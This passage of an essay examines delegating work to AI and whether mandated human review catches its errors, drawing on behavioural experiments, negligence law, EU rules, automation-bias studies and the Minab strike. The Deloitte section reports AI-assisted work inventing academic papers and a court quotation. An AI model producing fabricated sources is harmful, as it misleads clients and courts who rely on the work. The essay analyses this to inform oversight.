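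Participants chose whether to involve the AI, and those who did were more often people the researchers had classed as prosocial, who would normally give more. This makes it less likely that the difference arose because selfish people preferred the AI, and it supports Tontrup and Sprigman's explanation that the AI made keeping the money less uncomfortable. People who thought the AI bore more responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to involve it, though they might have adopted that view to justify their choice.

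Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found that people also delegate to AI when they have no money to gain from it. Their 5,639 participants chose between donating a mosquito net for one child and vitamin A supplements for seven, or let someone or something else decide. In the larger of two studies, 27.8% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 18.3% when it was another person. Those who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to AI, but people who felt little responsibility may have been more willing to delegate.

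Their stated reasons don't fit well with shedding responsibility. In the smaller study, 44% of those who delegated to AI said it would make a better decision, and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. Hüholt and Szech suspect that the praise for AI is partly an excuse. When people could delegate to AI, they rated its moral abilities at 2.81 out of 5 if the donation was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. The researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, so the stakes probably influenced what people believed, but only slightly.

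Early results reported in RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) contradict Tontrup and Sprigman. People made more generous choices in a dictator game when they delegated to AI, but cooperated less in three other games. One possible reason is that these participants told the AI in advance how to act, which might have made them think harder about what is fair, whereas Tontrup and Sprigman's AI only delivered a decision. A review, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), concludes that AI does not consistently strengthen or weaken cooperation. The evidence that delegation can change people's behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them more selfish.

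### Do other people blame them less?

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether delegating to a machine reduces punishment. Each of 149 participants solved logic puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. That participant could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

People whose own work failed received €0.85 on average, compared with €1.30 when a machine had failed on their behalf. When the delegate was a person, the corresponding averages were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People seemed more forgiving when a machine made the mistake, but the evidence is fairly weak because the researchers tested the two gaps separately and didn't test whether one was larger than the other. Participants delegated to machines about as often as to people, so they didn't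 exploit this leniency.

The leniency may disappear when a person keeps the final decision. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people punished selfish decisions similarly whether the decision-maker had followed advice from an AI or from a person. A lawyer who signs an AI-drafted brief also keeps the final decision, because she could have rejected the draft.

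### The moral crumple zone

People can also take too much of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a person who had little control over an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. The plant shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. A backup supply didn't work because someone had left its valves closed after a test. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the remaining pumps, and part of the core melted.

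The operators therefore did much to cause the accident. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full. Nothing in the room showed that the backup valves were closed, and managers had tolerated clogged filters for weeks. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error". A presidential commission later described wider failings but still wrote that the equipment was good enough to have prevented a major accident "except for human failures". The case fits Elish's idea fairly well, although we can't tell from headlines and official statements how much the public blamed the operators.

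A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a video on her phone and could probably have avoided the crash. They also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in its test cars, leaving one person to watch a machine that rarely needed help. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

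Uber's safety driver, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, could see what was happening if she looked. It seems fair to blame her, but less fair that she alone faced criminal charges when Uber had designed the job.

A lawyer who files a brief citing an invented case is usually not in a moral crumple zone, because she could have looked the case up. A doctor who has to approve AI-written prescriptions in seconds, without seeing the patient's records, would be much closer to being in one. Whether reviewers can catch errors even with enough time is a separate question.

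### Deloitte's refund

Organisations, as well as individuals, can answer for AI errors. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte's report cited academic papers that didn't exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media.

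Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released under freedom of information law show that Deloitte was slow to explain the errors. When the department asked about them in August, Deloitte's staff apologised and blamed badly transcribed references. In September, the firm told the Department of Finance that AI had probably contributed. Deloitte's staff had used AI to summarise a court case and complete and format citations. The employment department had agreed to Deloitte using AI to analyse computer code, but complained that nobody had told it AI had caused the errors. Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI.

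Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587.11 after the department demanded it back. The firm's chief risk officer oversaw a review of the report, and Deloitte corrected the references and the summary of the court case. It maintained that none of this affected its findings or recommendations, which may raise doubts about how much they had depended on the sources. In October, Deloitte (2025) sent the department an apology from its chief executive, who took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

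Deloitte was accountable in that it explained the outcome and refunded about 22% of the original contract price, but only after an outsider had found the errors. Its apology didn't identify who had used the AI or who should have checked its work, and mentioned only that "appropriate actions" were under way. That omission may have protected junior staff from blame for their managers' failings, but it also means the public can't tell whether anyone who could have prevented the errors suffered any consequences.

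### How professional norms enter the law

The department could recover money from Deloitte without suing, but a client or patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that a professional owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and harmed them as a result. To judge whether the professional fell short, courts ask what a reasonable practitioner would have done. Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, so a norm about delegating work to AI can influence a verdict even if no legislature has approved it.

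Courts don't have to accept common practice, though. In 1928 two tugs towing coal barges up the US east coast met a storm and lost two barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed forecasts that would have persuaded them to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), named after one of the tugs, Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because receivers were cheap and useful. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

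In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the reasoning as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a lawyer needs four hours, worth $1,000, to check a memo. If one AI draft in 20 contains an invented case, and such a case costs the client $50,000, the expected loss is $2,500, so skipping the check is negligent even if every other lawyer skips it. If better AI invents a case in only one draft in 100, the expected loss falls to $500 and the formula no longer requires the full check. The formula includes the client's loss whether or not anyone discovers the error, whereas a selfish lawyer would consider only what she herself would lose if caught.

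Medical malpractice law has traditionally given more weight to custom. Many US states treated doctors as careful if they followed customary practice, partly because judges and juries know little about medicine. In England, the *Bolam* test of 1957 protects a doctor who follows a responsible body of medical opinion, though since *Bolitho* (1997) judges can reject an opinion that is illogical. Some American courts have also overruled custom. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held eye doctors liable for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40.

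The choice between these approaches matters when delegation norms change. Suppose most doctors stop reading the prescription renewals that AI drafts for them, and a patient stays on a harmful drug as a result. A court that defers to custom would conclude that the doctor did what doctors normally do, and the standard of care would fall without anyone showing that the new practice was safe. A court that followed *The T.J. Hooper* would ask whether reading the renewal was worth the few minutes it took.

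When courts defer to customary practice, a doctor who departs from a norm risks legal liability as well as social disapproval. As long as few doctors rely on AI, one who relies on it and harms a patient can't defend herself by pointing to common practice. Once most doctors rely on it, a doctor who refuses to use it loses that defence. The law could therefore slow the spread of AI at first and speed it up later.

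Refusing to use AI could be negligent even before its use becomes common, if a cheap and reliable tool would have prevented the harm. However, the radio in *The T.J. Hooper* would have given the captains information but left the steering to them. The case is therefore a better argument for a duty to consult AI, such as having software look for tumours that a radiologist might miss, than for a duty to follow its advice.

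Courts usually learn about medical custom from expert witnesses, who may misjudge what their colleagues do and approve of, as students misjudge their classmates. If doctors hide their AI use, an expert could sincerely describe a custom that hardly anyone follows. A good survey of what doctors do and approve of would be better evidence.

### Who should pay?

Liability can reasonably stay with the person who signs because she is often the last person who can stop an error, and she knows what the work is for. Clients also know whom to hold responsible. If she is liable for whatever the AI does, she gains less from giving it a vague goal and not asking how it will achieve it.

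The threat of liability can improve an associate's checking of AI work only if she controls how well she checks it. If her firm allows 30 minutes for a check that takes four hours, a $10,000 penalty won't give her the time she needs. The firm sets the deadline, chooses the software and keeps much of the money saved, so it should bear some of the risk. In many countries, employers must already compensate people harmed by their employees' negligence at work, although professional discipline still falls mainly on individuals. Feier and colleagues argue that companies should be liable, partly because people may be too lenient when a machine fails.

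Developers can sometimes prevent errors far more cheaply than users can. Suppose an AI tool has 100,000 users, each of whom can expect to lose $100 a year to its mistakes, and the developer could halve those losses for $1 million. The improvement would save users $5 million a year, but no single user would pay for it. Competition might push the developer to make it if buyers could compare error rates, but they often can't. Liability would give the developer a reason to make it even if buyers never learned of the improvement.

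A developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose system, and a lawyer who ignores a clear warning to check citations shouldn't be able to shift liability to the company that gave the warning. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers injuries and damage to property, but not a client's purely financial loss from a bad memo.

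Sharing liability could also make people less careful if each expects someone else to check or pay. A sensible compromise would be for the firm to compensate the client in full, then recover part of the money from the developer if a defect in the tool contributed. The associate would face discipline if she skipped a check she had the time, information and authority to make. To prove any of this, the firm would need to record who instructed the AI and who checked its work. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the judge had to order the lawyer to provide that information after the errors were discovered.

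## Does required human review still involve human judgement?

Most rules that require human review leave it to employers to give reviewers the time, information and authority they need. Under the Tenth Circuit's rule, for example, a lawyer must certify that a human has verified every citation, but the court doesn't ask how long the check took or how many other briefs the reviewer had to check that day. European law describes the reviewer in more detail, which makes it clearer what such rules depend on.

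### What European law expects of a reviewer

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as "high-risk", including some in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

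None of this applies yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Because the right covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, companies have a reason to add a human reviewer who does very little, and courts have had to decide when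 such a review is enough to take a decision outside Article 22.

The leading judgment is *Case C‑634/21* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a negative score. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

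Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, reads the judgment as confirming that having a reviewer with no criteria and no authority to disagree is equivalent to having none. The court did not go that far, since it never examined how a bank employee should review a score. National cases support the point better. Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that staff had reviewed its software's fraud findings before it closed drivers' accounts, but the court found that these reviews were only symbolic (Eurofound, 2023). In Portugal, a university planned to use software that scored how likely students were to be cheating in online exams, and argued that professors would make the final decision. The data protection authority objected that professors without guidance on interpreting the scores might routinely approve them. Spain's authority, by contrast, accepted that employees of the bank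 Caixabank exercised independent judgement over customer profiles, although it fined the bank €6 million for other violations.

Both laws depend on conditions that they specify only in part:

| What the reviewer needs | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum, and no limit on her caseload | No minimum |
| Skill | Her employer must choose someone competent and trained | Not in the text, but the Portuguese authority expected guidance on how to read the scores |
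| Authority | She must be able to override the system | Not in the text, but regulators look for a real chance to decide differently |
| Willingness to disagree | She must be able to stay aware of automation bias | Courts and regulators judge it case by case from what reviewers did |

The largest gap in required human review is the time reviewers have to do it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between developers and the organisations that use their systems. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer has to finish in a day.

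Human oversight under the AI Act could also weaken a person's rights under the GDPR. Mike describes an argument by the legal scholar Claudio Sarra that real human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. On this reading, a bank that supervises its AI properly under the AI Act could leave a rejected applicant with a right to an explanation but not the GDPR's stronger right to contest the decision.

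### How checking can fade while the rule stays the same

Suppose a firm requires a named reviewer to approve every AI-drafted letter before it goes to a client. At first the drafts often contain mistakes, so the reviewers read closely. Then the AI improves until only one draft in 500 contains a serious error, and clients notice one in five of the errors that get through. A reviewer who approves 50 drafts a day without reading them will be caught about once in 2,500 drafts, or every ten weeks, and the rest of the time she will differ visibly from a careful colleague only in being faster.

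Her colleagues can see how many drafts she approves but not how many she reads. Some conclude that quick approval is normal. In Bicchieri's terms, their empirical expectation has changed, and anyone who was willing to check only because the others did has a reason to stop. If five of the firm's ten reviewers cut their time from 20 minutes a draft to four, the average falls to 12. A manager who sets next year's targets from that average will make the five careful reviewers look slow. New staff then learn the job at the faster pace and may never find out that anyone used to take longer.

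The written rule stays the same throughout this process, and everyone may still believe that reviewers *ought* to read every draft, so a survey of approval would suggest that the norm is strong.

Nobody seems to have followed this whole sequence in a profession, but there is good evidence for its first step. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for objects such as tools, as airport screeners search bags. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Rare errors are therefore harder to catch, even for someone who is trying, and an AI system's errors become rarer as it improves.

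The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar drift at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers found that hot gas was damaging the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, although the design did not allow for any such damage. The shuttle kept returning safely, so they came to accept that amount of damage, and later somewhat more. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of damage the "normalisation of deviance".

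The comparison with AI review is only an analogy. NASA's engineers examined the damaged rings and recorded why they thought the risk acceptable, whereas a reviewer who doesn't read a draft never sees its errors. In Vaughan's account, the engineers also believed they were following the rules, but someone who certifies that she has read a letter she hasn't opened knows she is breaking one. AI systems also improve, while the rings were no safer after each flight, so a firm may be right to check less than it used to. The problem in the invented firm is that nobody decided to check less or measured whether doing so was safe.

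### Can reviewers catch AI's errors?

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research on two kinds of mistake that automation bias produces. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag.

Even in simple tasks, whether reviewers correct an AI's mistakes depends partly on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Correcting a draft also takes extra work in most office software, where approving it takes one click but rejecting it means writing an explanation or redoing the draft.

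Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Those given sound advice throughout scored about 85%, while those given deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases scored about 73%. If the wrong advice affected only those three cases, it lowered scores on them by more than 20 points.

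Experience helps more, but wrong suggestions still mislead experienced people. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

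These experiments probably exaggerate some problems and understate others. No patient was at risk, and a doctor might look harder at a scan when one is. But the doctors given bad advice in Qazi's experiment received it in half of their cases, while reviewers at work may see hundreds of good drafts before a bad one, which could make them less likely to catch it.

A reviewer may also lose the skill she needs to notice errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight these growths on the screen but still did some examinations without it. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months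 before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards.

A fall of six percentage points is large for a skill these doctors had practised for years. But the study was observational, so something else may also have changed. The centres became much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, almost three quarters more than in the first. Tired doctors may miss more. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have grown used to waiting for the software to highlight things, in which case their detection rate could recover quickly if the software were removed permanently. The study measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes. The two are related, because a doctor who no longer scans the whole picture herself will also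 miss whatever the AI fails to highlight.

### One reviewer and a hundred drafts

Even an alert expert has limited time. Suppose AI produces 100 drafts a day and a proper review of each takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take more than 33 hours, and one reviewer working eight hours without breaks can read only 24. If four of the 100 drafts contain a serious error and she picks her 24 at random, she will find about one of the four on average, even if she catches every error in the drafts she reads. On roughly one day in three she will find none. If her employer still requires her name on all 100, she is certifying 76 drafts that she hasn't read.

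She could instead spend just under five minutes on each draft. If a quick look catches more than 24% of the errors, she will find more than she would by reading 24 drafts perfectly. So skimming can be rational, but calling it a full review would mislead clients.

The firm could hire four more reviewers, but that might cost more than the AI saves. It could also direct the one it has to the riskiest drafts. How much this helps depends on whether the AI's errors are predictable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. For the combined work of AI and reviewers to reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's. At 100 drafts a day, that means about 13 hours of reading for the first system and about 10 for the second. A firm that compares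 AI tools only on accuracy could miss this difference.

### Green's case against human-oversight policies

If reviewers are this limited, a rule that relies on them could do harm by making people trust a system they shouldn't. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't provide it.

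Part of Green's evidence comes from an experiment he ran with Yiling Chen (2019), which asked people to predict whether defendants awaiting trial would miss court or be arrested again. People who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they couldn't tell how accurate their own predictions or the algorithm's had been. They therefore provided little protection against the algorithm's errors and added some of their own.

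Green then argues that promising that a person will check each decision makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm that is too inaccurate or unfair to use at all. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the person who approved the result. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm in the first place and produce evidence that its planned form of review works. The public should be able to examine that evidence before the agency goes ahead.

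One reply is that the experiments show only that badly designed review fails. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight can be effective if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control and suitable intentions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. Green could accept this, because he proposes that agencies should show these conditions exist, so the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof.

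In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) argue that people in automated systems have several roles besides correcting errors. A caseworker can listen to a family whose benefits have stopped, explain the decision, and slow down a process that would otherwise cut off thousands of families overnight. A family might reasonably want this even if the caseworker is no more accurate than the algorithm. But an employer who hires her for these purposes shouldn't present her as a check on accuracy.

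A weak legal requirement can also be better than none. Uber's drivers could challenge its reviews because the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by machines. The court rejected Uber's claim that someone had reviewed their cases, a claim Uber wouldn't have needed to make without that restriction.

Green's evidence that reviewers often fail is stronger than his evidence that oversight policies legitimise bad systems. To establish the second claim, researchers would have to show that agencies would have rejected some of these systems without the promise of review, and nobody seems to have done so. His proposal would be worthwhile even without that evidence. Regulators could implement it using the kinds of tests discussed in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), which range from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether overseers prevent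 harm. A checklist would confirm that the bank has a reviewer and a stop button, but finding out how many wrong refusals she overturns would require a trial.

### "A human makes the final decision"

The US military's AI-assisted targeting in Iran is a severe test of what human approval can guarantee. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps staff choose targets and weapons. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as was possible before.

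On that first day, 28 February 2026, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. Press accounts differ on why the missiles hit the school.

In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. The school stood inside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on a target list for years. Analysts had overlooked new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. People would normally have reviewed the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but if they had only outdated information, they had little reason to doubt it.

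Later accounts gave AI a larger role. In September, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures, including over-reliance on AI. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

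These accounts are partly compatible, because software that draws on an outdated list can recommend an outdated target. They differ on whether reviewers would have caught the mistake if they had trusted the software less.

As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), so the public doesn't know who approved the target, what that person saw, how long they had, or whether they had ever rejected one of Maven's recommendations. The figure of 1,000 targets works out at one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long each review took, because many people can review targets at the same time and some of the work was done long before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks the time available to reviewers is "exceedingly small", but he gives no figure.

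David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on the strike. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose model Claude was reportedly part of the system, had said in June that a human makes the final decision, while acknowledging that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike (The Next Web, 2026). Both may well be right, but a person could have approved the target in every version of events reported in the press, and the school was still hit. Their claim identifies who should answer for the strike. To know whether that person exercised judgement, we would need answers that the Pentagon hasn't published.

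Some of those answers may not exist. Airwars' separate investigation, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), quotes a US military spokesperson as saying the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. Without records of when AI was used, the military can't compare the errors of reviewers who relied on it with the errors of those who didn't. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

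### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that itself needs testing. The most direct test is to plant errors and see how many the reviewer catches. Airports already test screeners this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A firm could put 20 known errors into a reviewer's drafts over a month. If she finds 12, she is catching about 60%, although with so few errors the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

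Planted errors may also improve reviewers' performance. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people missed fewer rare targets after short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback on what they missed. The firm would have to remove every planted error before a letter went out, and vary the errors so that reviewers didn't learn to spot only the planted ones.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Showing them the AI's explanation can increase over-reliance, unless the explanation makes the answer easy to verify. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that people like measures such as deciding first less than tools that demand little effort. Deciding first is also more practical for a diagnosis than for a ten-page letter, because a reviewer who had to write her own letter before reading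 the AI's would save no time.

Requiring reviewers to record their reasons has some support from older research. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors in a flight simulation when they had to account for their overall performance or accuracy. Writing a short reason for each approval might have a similar effect, and the record would help a court reconstruct what happened. But reviewers can paste in the same sentence every time or have AI write it, so someone has to read a few of the reasons and ask the reviewers about them.

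The main argument for protected review time is that no reviewer can do 33 hours of work in eight. There is also some experimental support. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that giving people more time on cases where the AI's confidence was low helped them reject its wrong answers. Extra time won't help if the reviewer lacks the information to spot the error, as may have been true in Minab, or if her manager still rewards speed.

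Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of how often the AI is wrong, but leaves most errors uncorrected, as with Utah's prescription renewals. It works best for deciding how much review a task needs. If the error rate in the sample rises, the firm can go back to reading everything until it finds the cause.

Automated checks aren't affected by fatigue or by colleagues' habits. Software can confirm that all thirty cases in a brief exist before a lawyer starts reading, which leaves her more time to judge whether they support the argument. After Minab, US Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The added verification could identify a school that analysts had missed. But if the second system uses the same outdated data as the first, it will repeat the error, and reviewers may check even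 less carefully because the two results match.

A firm could combine several of these. In the example with 100 drafts, suppose automated checks flag 20 drafts that contain three of the four errors. The reviewer could read those 20, then use her remaining time to read four others chosen at random. She would expect to find about three errors a day instead of one, if she catches every error in the drafts she reads. Over time, she could tell from the randomly chosen drafts whether the automated checks were missing errors.

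Publishing how often each reviewer overrides the AI is a more doubtful remedy. A rate near zero could mean that the reviewer isn't reading the drafts, or that the AI is nearly always right. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts contain serious errors. A perfect reviewer would override only those 20, or 2%. If her managers regard anything below 5% as rubber-stamping, she has to object to 30 more drafts, and the easiest way is to reword sentences that were already fine. A careless colleague could reach 5% without finding any of the 20 errors. In Almog's study, freelancers accepted fewer of the AI's answers and became less accurate when an evaluator could see how often they accepted them, which suggests that people would adjust to such a measure. A firm would do better to have a second person check a sample of each reviewer's decisions for errors. It could keep the override rates private and use them to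 decide whom to talk to first, such as someone who has approved 5,000 drafts in a row.
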